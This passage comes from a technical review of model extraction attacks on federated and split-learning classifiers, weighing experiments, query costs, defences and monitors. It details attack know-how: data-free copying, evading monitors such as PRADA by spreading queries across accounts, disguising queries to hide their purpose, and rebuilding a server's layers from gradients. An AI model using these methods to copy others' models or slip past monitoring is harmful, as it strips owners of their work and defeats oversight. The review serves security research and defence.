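Ahamed and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each class and is zero when those probabilities are identical. The divergence fell as the number of queries rose, and at 25,000 queries it was nearly the same for the three CIFAR-10 ResNets. It cannot be used to compare the two network designs, because the ResNet figures are about 65 times smaller than the CNN figures even though the ResNet copies agreed with their victims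 less often.

### What pre-training added

Pre-training helped the attacker far more than the choice between central and federated training did. With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it raised the copy's accuracy by 11 to 15 points. With 25,000 queries the gain was about 7 points, because the larger set of answers made up for some of the missing pre-training. A pre-trained copy made with 10,000 queries was better than any ResNet copy trained from scratch with 25,000, so pre-training cut the number of queries needed by more than half. On the easier FashionMNIST task, the gain at 25,000 queries was only about one point.

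The paper's tables don't fully support some of its claims about these gains. Ahamed and colleagues report an improvement of 12.21 points with 10,000 queries, but that figure is for the centrally trained victim. The gains against the federated victims were 11.6 points with five clients and 10.5 with ten.

They also describe their best CIFAR-10 copy, at 76.12% accuracy, as closely matching a baseline of 76.52% and "effectively replicating" the victim. But the copy came from the ten-client ResNet, which scored 82.39%, so it was 6.3 points less accurate than its victim. The two models predicted different classes for about a quarter of the test images. No victim in the tables has an accuracy of 76.52%, and the nearest is the ten-client CNN at 76.57%.

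Another claim is that a pre-trained copy needs only 20,000 queries to overtake the best CNN copy made with 25,000. The two copies are of different victims, a ResNet and a CNN, and in the central case the pre-trained copy scored 73.67%, slightly below the CNN copy's 73.70%.

Ahamed and colleagues do not say which images their ResNet was pre-trained on. A network already trained on thousands of labelled images of cats and lorries gets part of its accuracy from those labels, not from the victim. Such omissions are common. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that 29 did not report whether the copy started from pre-trained weights. Only seven reported this for the victim.

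### The missing control

A copy's accuracy does not show how much the attacker gained from querying the victim. The attacker in this experiment had up to 25,000 images from the same collection as the victim's training data. Someone with those images and the correct labels could have trained a good model without any queries. To separate the effect of the queries from that of the images, the experiment needed a control in which the same network was trained on the same images with their true labels.

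In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model trained on a billion Instagram images. They sent it unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained a copy on its answers. They counted the attack as a success only if the copy outperformed a network trained on ImageNet's own labels. Such a copy has learned something from the original model's private data that the public labels could not provide.

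The lack of a control matters most on MNIST. The central CNN victim was 98.94% accurate, so if it did equally well on the attacker's images, all but about 53 of its 5,000 answers were the true labels. The copy trained on those answers reached 98.53%, but training on 5,000 correct labels would probably have given much the same result. With 25,000 queries, the copy reached 99.39%, which was higher than the victim's accuracy.

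Measuring fidelity does not solve the problem, because two accurate models agree on most images even if neither has had any contact with the other. If one model is wrong on 1.06% of images and another on 1.47%, they can disagree on at most 2.53%, so their fidelity must be at least 97.47%. Ahamed and colleagues measured a fidelity of 98.48% for a pair with these error rates, and almost all of it follows from both models being good at reading digits. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks generally work better on MNIST than on harder tasks. One attack they reviewed, which queries the victim with random noise, worked on MNIST classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10.

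CIFAR-10 is more informative because the victims make many more mistakes for a copy to reproduce. Surprisingly, the pre-trained copy of the central victim gave the true label on 75.8% of test images and the victim's label on only 70.9%, so it had learned to classify photographs but imitated the victim poorly.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues added the missing control, a copy trained on the true labels instead of the victim's outputs. They gave the attacker a share of a centrally trained victim's training data and compared this copy with two others, one trained on the victim's full probabilities and one on its top labels. The three copies were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and on a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and they learned at about the same speed. Shafran and colleagues conclude that when the attacker has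 the right data, the victim serves mainly as a source of labels.

Shafran and colleagues' results also suggest that an outsider could do much better than the one in the federated experiment. Their CIFAR-10 victim had 95.54% accuracy, and the attacker's copy reached 79.21% with 5,000 images and 92.09% with 25,000. With the same numbers of images, the best copies in the federated experiment reached about 67% and 76%. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Shafran and colleagues had a better victim and used the victim's own training images. But the low accuracy of the copies in the federated experiment is no reason to think that federated models are hard to copy.

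Extraction can still be worthwhile as a cheap source of labels. Shafran and colleagues give a 2024 price of 4 cents per image for hand labelling through Amazon. At that price, 25,000 labels would cost $1,000, compared with $12.50 for the same number of API answers at Google's 2016 price. They argue that the threat from extraction is often exaggerated because the attacker still has to collect suitable data. This argument is good when the data are everyday photographs, which anyone can find and many people can label. They acknowledge that labels for medical images can cost much more. A hospital federation's model might be the cheapest source of those labels.

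### Attacks without the victim's kind of data

Oliynyk and colleagues would classify the attacker's half of CIFAR-10 as "original data", the most favourable of their four categories. An outsider who wants to copy a bank's or hospital's model will rarely have data this close to the private training set.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured how much the choice of query images affects the copy's accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 victim, trained centrally, was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with images from CIFAR-100, a collection drawn from the same source but with different classes, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The choice mattered less for a simpler victim, which read SVHN's house numbers. Even random noise produced a copy of that model with over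 84% accuracy.

They then developed an attack that needs no real images. It trains two networks together: the copy, and a generator that turns random numbers into images. The generator tries to make images on which the copy and the victim disagree, and the copy tries to remove the disagreement. For one image, they measure the disagreement as

L = Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

where vᵢ and sᵢ are the victim's and the copy's raw scores for class i, and the sum runs over all classes.

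An API normally returns probabilities instead of raw scores, but the attacker can approximate the scores well from them. The logarithm of each probability equals the raw score minus a constant that is the same for every class. Truong and colleagues found that the raw scores of their victim models averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the average of the logarithms removes the constant. For probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Their average is −1.42, so the recovered scores are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88.

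To train the generator, the attacker also needs to know how to change an image to increase the disagreement, which would normally require access to the victim's internals. The attacker estimates this by altering the image very slightly in a random direction, querying the victim again and checking whether the disagreement has grown. One random direction per image was enough, although it gave a very crude estimate. In the standard setting, the attacker used five of every seven queries to train the copy and the other two to train the generator.

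The copy of the house-number model reached 95.2% accuracy after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the victim model. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1%, or 400 queries for each image in the victim's training set. This total excludes the queries an attacker would use to find good training settings.

In 2020 the CIFAR-10 attack showed that a model can be copied even if its training data is private, but the attack was poor value for money. At Google's 2016 price it would have cost $10,000, whereas Shafran and colleagues estimated that labelling the whole collection by hand would cost about $2,400. The attack saves money only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents.

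### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that use real images usually need far fewer queries than attacks with artificial images, which usually needed millions. Oliynyk and colleagues found that most of the experiments in their review used under 50,000, with many between 10,000 and 50,000, so the federated tests were typical. Real services may allow far fewer. A 2024 survey of practitioners cited in the review found limits as low as 100 or 1,000 queries for some deployed models, and outsiders could not query most models at all, but unlimited access was the second most common answer. An attacker can also save queries by copying only the classes of interest, which one of the reviewed studies found easier than copying the whole model.

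Public image generators have since reduced the number of queries needed for attacks without real data. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They trained a network on the pictures, with the class in the prompt as the label. Then they sent some of the pictures to the victim model and trained the network further on the victim's outputs. With 5,000 queries, their CIFAR-10 copy reached about 81.5% accuracy, while earlier data-free methods were still close to random guessing.

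This result makes the reduction in queries needed for extraction look larger than it is. The network had already reached 80.6% before it queried the victim, so the 5,000 answers added only about one point. The victim contributed more at larger budgets. Accuracy rose to 87.86% with 200,000 queries, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.5% with 150,000. The attacker must also know the class names and have a generator that can draw them, which is easy for everyday classes such as lorries and frogs but may be hard for a factory's private list of defects.

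*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses a generator differently. It searches the compact codes from which Stable Diffusion builds images for pictures whose classification by the victim is uncertain. The attacker also queries small variations of each picture to learn where the victim's answer changes. Because the generator already makes realistic images, the attacker does not waste thousands of early queries on noise. On the house-number task, the copy agreed with the victim on 52.1% of images after 2,000 queries, over 16 percentage points better than earlier data-free methods.

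That budget is a thousandth of the one Truong and colleagues used on the same task, but the copy's labels differ from the victim's on almost half of all images, so it is a poor substitute. Thesia and Suthar describe an API that returns only the top label, yet their search is guided by the spread of the victim's probabilities. A single label doesn't reveal that spread, although an attacker could estimate it from the labels of neighbouring images.

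In studies of other kinds of model, the resources needed to make a copy vary. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) covers graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to one another, such as accounts connected by payments. On three additional graphs, attacks with synthetic data typically came within 5 points of the strongest attacks with real data. The benchmark's results suggest that choosing informative queries matters more than sending many. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes recent attacks that need no real data and work on text, or on text and images together.

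With language models, additional queries can make the copy worse. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares four attacks with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. One attack, Model Leeching, produced a much less capable copy with 10,000 queries than with 1,000. Two others produced copies that kept their abilities at 10,000 queries, but their answers resembled the victim's much less and were of lower quality. So although copies improved steadily with more queries in the federated image tests, copies of a federated language model may not.

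The victim model's own pre-training may also affect how easily it can be copied. Thesia and Suthar cite a 2025 analysis by Raj and colleagues, who found that image models fine-tuned from large general-purpose ones were significantly easier to copy than traditional convolutional networks. The attacker can start from a similar public model and needs to learn only what fine-tuning changed. If this holds more widely, fine-tuning a public model makes an outsider's work easier whether the training is federated or central.

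### Uneven data, larger federations and personalised models

No published experiment appears to have tested an outsider's attack on a model trained by thousands of clients, as a phone federation's may be.

No one seems to have tested how an outsider's attack on the finished model changes with how unevenly data is spread across the clients. The closest test is in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023), where the attacker has training data from only some of the classes. That attacker is a client who already holds part of the model, so the result is weak evidence of what a customer with only API access could do.

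Very uneven data often makes the averaged model less accurate, so the outsider would get worse labels and train a worse copy. This would hardly count as protection, because honest customers would receive the same wrong answers. A fair experiment would compare centrally trained and federated victim models of equal accuracy, repeat each attack several times and include a copy trained on true labels. It would also use query images from outside the federation. For example, an outsider could use public chest X-rays to query a model trained on several hospitals' private ones.

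Some federations personalise the global model for each client, so that a hospital's version suits its own patients and scanners. An outsider who queries one hospital's service would copy that version, which might work less well elsewhere. Querying several hospitals would give the attacker a broader set of answers, but the versions could label the same scan differently, and the attacker would have to choose between the labels.

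## Tests of defences at the prediction interface

A company that sells a model's predictions sends the same kind of answer to an honest customer and to someone copying the model. It can make the answers less informative, ration them, or look for customers whose queries resemble an attack, and all of these measures can also affect honest customers. In their survey of distributed computing, Zhao and colleagues express the company's problem as a constrained optimisation:

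maximise E[ℓ(copy(x), M(x))], subject to E[ℓ(D(x), M(x))] ≤ t

M(x) is the model's true answer to input x, D(x) is the answer the company sends, and ℓ measures how much two answers differ. The company wants the attacker's copy to be as wrong as possible while keeping the average error for honest customers at or below a limit t. If t is zero, honest customers get exact answers, and so does the attacker unless the company can tell the attacker from the customers.

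*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter limit on how far the defence may change the model's answers. In every answer, the most likely class must stay the same, and the absolute changes to the probabilities must not sum to more than a fixed amount. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the defence and will try to undo it before training the copy.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

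Suppose a hospital federation's model gives a chest X-ray a probability of 0.62 for pneumonia, 0.27 for fluid on the lungs and 0.11 for neither. Rounded to one decimal place, these become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a total change of 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.06. The ratio between the first two probabilities now appears to be 2 instead of 2.3, but the attacker can still see the ranking and roughly how confident the model is. If the service returned only "pneumonia", which is equivalent to probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, the total change would be 0.76 and the attacker would learn nothing about the other two classes.

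Rounding barely protects a simple model. An outsider could recover the banks' two-feature fraud model from three exact answers. With rounding, as the outsider gradually changes an input, the answer jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 where the true probability is 0.55. About 20 queries, each halving the remaining interval, locate that jump to one part in a million, which again gives the outsider an exact equation. Three such points, not all from the same jump, determine the weights, so the attack takes roughly 60 queries instead of three.

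In 2024, Tang and colleagues measured the effect on four larger, centrally trained image classifiers. The attacker sent up to 50,000 photographs from a different public collection, or altered versions of a smaller set. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best copy from twelve attacks.

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy from full scores | Copy from scores with one decimal | Copy from labels only |
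|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.7 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 |
| 200 bird species | 82.2 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

Returning only labels reduced the attacker's accuracy by 18 points on the bird dataset but by less than 2 on CIFAR-10, probably because the datasets differ in the number and similarity of their classes. The full prediction for an unfamiliar photograph shows how much it resembles each of 200 species, and a label discards nearly all of that information.

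An attacker can recover some of the missing information by sending slightly shifted or rotated versions of each image and averaging the labels. If the label changes often, the model's confidence was low. This raised the accuracy of the copied bird classifier from 49.1% to the 53.3% in the table, but required several queries per image.

### Noise in the answers

A company can also alter the scores to mislead the copy's training. One such defence, Maximizing Angular Deviation, chooses the change that turns the copy's weight updates furthest from their correct direction. On the bird task, it limited the copy to 49.9% accuracy when the attacker was unaware of the defence. An attacker who knew the method applied it to many possible sets of unaltered scores, kept those that produced the scores received, and averaged them. That attacker's copy reached 71.2%, almost the same as with no defence.

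Tang and colleagues designed their own defence to resist this. It groups similar answers and returns one representative answer for each group, so the attacker cannot tell which member was the true answer. The best copy of the bird model then reached 55.6%, slightly more than with labels only, but honest customers still received scores.

However, those scores can be badly wrong. The tests allowed the scores to change by a total of 1.0, so the X-ray answer of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11 could become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The diagnosis would stay the same, but a doctor who orders a second reading whenever the model is unsure would not order one.

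Random noise has a different weakness, which is that an attacker can average it out by repeating a query. If a service flips each yes-or-no answer independently with 10% probability, the majority of five answers to the same question is wrong less than 1% of the time. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for the yes-or-no models it covers, randomised answers increase the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor. The service could always give the same answer to a repeated question, but the attacker could then query similar inputs instead.

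Later tests have also favoured the attacker. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tests defences for image classifiers that return only labels. Defences that altered the input before classification, or took a vote over many points around it, usually reduced the copy's accuracy by no more than 1%. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), the service changed 10% of its labels at random. The paper's new attack still outperformed the older attacks, and honest customers received the same wrong labels.

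Several major providers of language models alter their outputs to hinder copying, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). But researchers have mostly tested these defences against attackers who ask each question once and train on the answer. Good new questions are often harder to obtain than extra answers, so a real attacker might ask the best ones several times. An attacker might also paraphrase each answer, or translate it into another language and back, before training on it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* includes this approach in its test design.

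### Noise in the training

Differentially private training adds noise during training to protect individual records rather than the model, by limiting how much the model can reveal about any one record. Extraction cannot weaken that guarantee, because nothing an attacker calculates from the model's answers can reveal more about a record than the model itself does. A federation that worries about patients' privacy therefore has a good reason to use it.

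An outsider can still learn the function of a model whose weights contain noise. Three exact answers from the banks' fraud model are enough to recover its weights with the noise included, and those are the weights the banks use. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) likewise treats the privacy of training records and the secrecy of a function as separate matters.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. If ε is 1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, but for 100 records the limit is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to matter in practice. A useful model depends on patterns that run through thousands of records, and an extracted model reproduces those patterns. If the noise makes the victim model less accurate, the copy will probably be worse too, but honest customers will also get less accurate predictions.

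### Limits on the number of queries

A query limit reduces the data available to the attacker. In Ahamed and colleagues' experiment, cutting the budget from 25,000 queries to 5,000 lowered the best CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by about 9 points. But with a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account can collect 25,000 answers in 25 days, and 25 accounts can collect them in a day. A lower limit would slow the attack, but a busy hospital may need 1,000 predictions a day.

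*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while keeping control over their use, includes a theorem on how many answers an owner can safely give. To prevent copies with an error below a, the owner must keep the number of answers N below

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / a²

where d measures the model's complexity, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. Preventing only copies with less than 5% error allows four times as many answers as preventing copies with less than 10%. The formula does not give a usable number for a particular neural network, since that would require values for c and d. It also counts every answer the attacker receives, so a limit per account satisfies it only if attackers cannot open more accounts.

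### Watching for unusual queries

Monitoring could let a company act against attackers without affecting other customers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) points out that detection does not protect a model by itself. The company must still block the account or change the answers it receives before the attacker has enough data.

In 2018, Kesarwani and colleagues proposed an extraction warning that estimates how much of the model a customer's queries could have revealed. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distances between one customer's queries, which tend to follow a bell curve when the queries are ordinary. An attacker who sends many slightly altered versions of the same images produces a different pattern, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from the curve.

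Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared PRADA with six other monitors on queries to language models. They adapted all seven to judge windows of 1,500 queries. Their own monitor turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the incoming queries with past honest ones using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

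MMD² = average similarity within the honest queries + average similarity within the incoming queries − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.30. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same source.

| Monitor | False alarms on honest windows | Detected, all attack queries | Detected, 10% attack queries | Detected, 5% attack queries |
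|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 7.3% | 77.8% | 25.4% | 18.9% |
| MMD | 0.3% | 100% | 93.7% | 59.0% |

MMD is clearly the better monitor. Even the 59% detection rate would be strong if it held for every attacker, because one who needs 5,000 answers and sends 75 queries per window must get through 67 windows. However, the 59% is an average over fourteen pairings of attack and honest queries. Attack queries based on Wikipedia text were harder to detect than medical questions or queries built from templates, so some attackers might pass many windows while others fail at the first.

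PRADA also needs about 100 queries from an account before its test is meaningful. An attacker with 2,500 queries can stay below that by dividing them among 26 accounts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this by switching accounts after every query, and PRADA's detection fell to zero. Pooling the traffic from all accounts did not solve the problem, because once the attacker mixed in enough ordinary queries, a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would also have flagged many honest customers.

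### A theoretical limit on monitoring

Better monitors may catch more attacks, but Karchmer proved in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) that for some models no efficient monitor can guarantee protection. The theorem concerns defences that judge customers by the distribution of their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, an efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness cannot be sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can represent.

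The attack uses a method from Canetti and Karchmer for hiding the purpose of a query. For example, suppose a model reads three bits and returns 1 if exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. To learn the answer for 100 without sending 100, an attacker first sends two random inputs, 110 and 011, and receives 1 for each. The attacker then adds both inputs to 100, bit by bit and without carrying (so 1 + 1 = 0), and sends the result, 001. The model returns 1 again. Adding the three answers in the same way gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, which is the model's answer for 100.

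In the full method, the attacker combines many random inputs and flips a few bits of the result, so that the company cannot use linear algebra to uncover the pattern. This makes some of the decoded answers wrong, but for decision trees the attacker can combine many of them to build a good approximation. Telling the disguised queries apart from random inputs would mean solving a version of learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden rule like the one above when some of the answers are wrong. The theorem assumes that this problem is hard even for algorithms with subexponential running time, which nobody has proved. If the assumption holds, an efficient monitor that admits honest customers with random inputs must also admit the attacker.

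Real customers do not send random bits to an X-ray model, and a monitor would easily notice one who did. Karchmer extends the technique to some other distributions, but only if the features vary independently and the model depends on very few of them. Features in patient records are often not independent; age and blood pressure, for example, tend to rise together. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that a monitor for X-rays must fail.

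A defender can restrict queries as well as observe them. The attack needs a free choice of inputs, so a service could accept only scans that a registered scanner has digitally signed. The attack may also need a great many queries, so limits and fees still matter. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a defence that requires computing time from the customer. The customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model.

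The company could also respond by changing its answers, but Canetti and Karchmer have a version of their method for that case. The attacker mixes in test queries whose correct answers they already know, disguised so that the company cannot pick them out, and stops if the answers are wrong. An outsider may have trouble finding such examples, but a client in the federation may have its own labelled records.

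### When a client is also a customer

Clients have a reason to query the finished model only if they lack its full weights, either because they saw only an early version, as many phones do, or because they hold only part of the model. Nobody appears to have tested an interface defence against such a client, so the evidence has to come from experiments on centrally trained models.

The client can send its own records, which resemble both the training data and the queries of honest customers. A monitor like Liu and colleagues' detects differences between attack queries and honest ones, so if there are none, it will flag the attack only as often as it raises false alarms (0.3% of windows in their tests). This is an inference from how the monitor works, because the attackers in their tests mostly drew queries from different sources than honest customers did. *Attackers Can Do Better* warns against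 making monitors stricter in this case, because flagging data from the model's own field would harm paying customers.

Some defences give wrong answers only to queries that don't resemble the training data, and these would not affect the client's queries. They are also harder to set up in a federation because the server has never seen the raw training data. The company would have to learn what normal data looks like from past queries or ask the clients for help.

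Schwarzer and colleagues tested the sharing of queries among accounts on a centrally trained model. Their method does not depend on how the victim model was trained, so it should work equally well against a federated one. If fifty hospitals each sent 500 queries, they would together collect 25,000 answers, and each would look like a low-volume customer. Nobody has yet shown this with real clients, whose data differ.

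A server cannot run any of the monitors above if it cannot read the queries. A hospital, for example, may refuse to show its patients' scans to the service and insist on encrypted queries, which the server can process without reading. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues copied a digit classifier through such a service in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*. With 1,000 labelled images of their own and 4,000 queries, they made a copy with about 88% accuracy, compared with 96% for the original. Digits are easy to classify, and the labelled images must account for part of that result.

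Returning only labels, one of the most effective defences in Tang and colleagues' tests, may also do little against a client. It lowered the attacker's result on birds by 18 points when the query photographs came from an unrelated collection. A client's own records are much closer to the training data and may already carry correct labels, so the client probably depends less on the detailed scores that this defence withholds. The client's gain from querying then depends on how much the model learned from other clients' data, and no experiment has yet measured that.

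## Experiments on clients that hold only part of the model

A client in ordinary federated learning can keep the whole model by saving a file. Split federated learning prevents this because the server never sends out the later layers. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) proposed the design mainly for devices too weak to train a whole network, but also presented it as better protection for the model. Later experiments tested whether a client can rebuild the missing layers and whether the server can rebuild the client's layers.

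### One step of split training

SplitFed has two servers. The main server trains the later layers, and a "fed server" averages the clients' layers. For each batch of training examples, the client sends the main server the outputs of the cut layer (the last one it holds), along with the correct labels. The main server uses both to calculate the loss and adjust its layers. It then sends back the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each of those outputs changed slightly.

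At the end of the round, the clients send their layers to the fed server, which averages them with FedAvg and returns the result. If the labels are also private, the client can hold the last few layers as well as the first few and calculate the loss itself.

Suppose the client's layers output a single number a, and the server's part of the model multiplies it by a single weight w to get the prediction. The loss is half the squared error. The client sends a = 2 with the label y = 3. If w is 0.5, the server predicts 1 and returns only the gradient of the loss with respect to a, which is (wa − y) × w = (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. The client does not receive the weight or the prediction. Because the gradient is negative, a larger a would reduce the loss, so the client adjusts its layers to increase a.

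Thapa and colleagues concluded from the design that clients cannot infer the server's parameters, because they see only these gradients. They did not test this. *Oops!… They Stole it Again*, a 2025 review, still lists keeping each party's model confidential among the main goals of split learning.

In the small example, though, the gradients reveal the weight. The client knows that (2w − 3) × w = −1, which has two solutions, 0.5 and 1. If it next sends a = 1 with the label 0, the gradient is w² = 0.25, and only 0.5 fits both gradients. This calculation does not extend far beyond such a small example. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* cites earlier work showing that for a certain two-layer network, gradients leave some signs undetermined, and the attacker needs predictions to determine them. An attacker facing several hidden layers can get only an approximate copy.

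### Five ways to replace the server's layers

*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* tested five such attacks in 2023. The attacker is a client that has the exact weights of the client layers and knows the design of the server's layers, but not their weights. It can send any input with any label and receive a gradient, but the server returns no predictions.

- **Craft** starts from random images and uses the gradients to alter each one until the victim model assigns it to a chosen class with little loss. The attacker then trains new server layers on these images.
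- **GAN** trains a generator to make such images, so the attacker does not have to craft them one by one.
- **Gradient matching** uses real images from another collection. The attacker trains the new layers until they return the same gradients as the server's.
- **Train** uses no gradients. The attacker joins new layers to the client layers it already has and trains them on its own labelled examples.
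- **SoftTrain** does the same, but also requests gradients for wrong labels and uses them to estimate how similar the classes look to the victim.

When the researchers lifted the ban on predictions, older attacks produced accurate copies even if the server kept many layers. A server can easily withhold predictions during training, which doesn't require them. But a client that later wants to use the finished model needs predictions, and if the server supplies them, the client can attack the model as any customer could, with the added advantage of already holding part of it.

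### What the client's own layers are worth

The victim was VGG-11, an 11-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 to 91.89% accuracy. In the first setting, the model was already trained and its server layers hardly changed. The attacker could make 100,000 gradient queries, and for Train and SoftTrain it had 1,000 training images. In the second setting, ten clients trained the model from scratch, and Train and SoftTrain used one client's 5,000 images. As a control, the researchers trained an entire new VGG-11 on the attacker's images alone. The table gives the accuracy of each copy in per cent, by the number of layers the server kept.

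| Attack | Trained model: 2 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers | From scratch: 2 layers | 5 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 91.6 | 83.5 | 35.5 | 86.0 | 35.6 | 15.3 |
| GAN | 91.9 | 84.9 | 18.8 | 86.0 | 40.0 | 17.5 |
| Gradient matching | 92.0 | 80.3 | 12.5 | 53.1 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Train | 92.1 | 90.8 | 70.3 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 78.6 |
| SoftTrain | 92.0 | 90.5 | 71.3 | 90.3 | 87.0 | 56.8 |
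| Control | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

With five server layers and 1,000 images, Train reached 90.8%, about one point below the victim, while the control reached 49.6%. The 41-point difference comes from the six layers the client received as an ordinary participant. Those layers had been trained on far more data than the attacker owned, and the new layers needed only a few examples to make use of them.

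The most effective attack takes nothing from the server, so hiding or distorting the gradients would not stop it. A watermark in the server's layers would not carry over to the copy, because the copy's later layers are new. The attacker also doesn't need to know the server's design. Train still reached at least 90.1% when the researchers made the replacement layers longer, shorter, wider or narrower. Even with eight layers to replace, the attack took about five minutes on one graphics card.

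The control does not test whether the first six layers of a public image network would have worked as well. If so, the client could have built much the same model without joining the federation. Ahamed and colleagues showed how much a pre-trained network can add when labelled examples are few, so running this comparison could change how much of the 41 points counts as theft.

The client's layers were less useful when the server kept eight of the eleven. With 1,000 images, Train still beat the control by about 21 points. With 5,000 images in training from scratch, it reached 78.6%, only six points above the control's 72.6%. A hospital with plenty of its own records might not think so small a gain justifies breaking an agreement.

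When the server kept five layers, attacks without training data reached at most 40.0% in training from scratch, according to the paper's table. The paper's text overstates this result as around 86%, which is the table's figure for two server layers.

The researchers also used the Train copy to prepare an attack on the victim model. They made tiny changes to images so that the copy would classify them as a chosen, incorrect class, then tested the images on the victim. All of the images fooled the victim when the server held five layers, and 34% did when it held eight.

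### Gradients that change during training

The attacks that rely on gradients did much worse against a model in training because the server's layers kept changing. In the small example, if w moves from 0.5 to 0.8 between the client's two queries, the second gradient is 0.64, and no single value of w fits both gradients. Similarly, an image that Craft adjusted for the model at one stage of training may not suit the finished model.

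Attacking late in training helps because the weights change more slowly by then. The researchers started these attacks at epoch 160 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but gradient matching still failed almost completely when the server held five layers. Sending noise, or real images with wrong labels, also lowered the accuracy of the model being copied by 2 to 3 points.

*EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the changing gradients to help the attacker. The attacker starts training its copy in the first epoch, alongside the victim, using images from a generator that the server's gradients guide. The images change as the server's layers change, so the copy learns from a wider variety of them. The attacker also rotates among ten generators, because a single one tends to make nearly identical images. It blends generated images with real ones, or with each other, and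 uses the server's gradients to keep the blends recognisable to the victim.

In a federation of five clients with five server layers, this attack produced a copy with 81.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using no training data, compared with 45.45% for the earlier GAN attack and 89.18% for the victim model. Most of the improvement came from starting the attack early, which alone raised the copy's accuracy to 74.06%.

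The gradients mattered less when the attacker had real data. With 50 training images, EMGAN reached 83.65% and Train 71.71%, a gap of about 12 points. With 200 images, they reached 85.85% and 83.35%, a gap of 2.5 points. EMGAN is therefore mainly useful to free-riders and clients with very little data. A client with a few hundred good examples can get almost the same result without sending the server anything suspicious.

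### Uneven data and harder tasks

The attacks with training data depend on which classes the attacker has seen. When each client had images from only two of the ten classes, EMGAN with 50 images reached 19.49% accuracy. That is about the most one would expect, since the generator made images only for labels in the attacker's data, and those two classes make up 20% of the test images. Without training data, the generator can make images for any class, and the copy reached 65.47%, slightly above the victim's own low accuracy of 63.25%.

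The 2023 experiments are hard to reconcile with this. In them, Train reached 79.30% accuracy with five server layers and images from two classes. Layers trained on only two labels should not be able to predict the other eight classes, so the attacker may have had more information than the description suggests.

Extraction also did worse on harder tasks. With 1,000 training images and five server layers, Train nearly matched the victim's accuracy on handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the copy fell more than 20 points below the victim, which scored only 68.64%. Part of this gap arises because the attacker has fewer images per class, since 1,000 images provide 100 per class on CIFAR-10 but only ten on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the copy was about 10 points less accurate than the victim even when the server kept only two layers.

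However, a large number of classes does not guarantee protection. On a 62-class set of handwritten characters, SoftTrain reached 74.46% accuracy with five server layers, almost equal to the victim's 74.62%. The network's design also matters. With a similar share of the layers on the server, Train did much worse against a 20-layer ResNet than against VGG-11.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that EMGAN also weakens as the number of classes or server layers grows. The strongest results therefore come from small images and modest networks and are poor evidence about a large medical model.

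### Protecting the model or the clients' data

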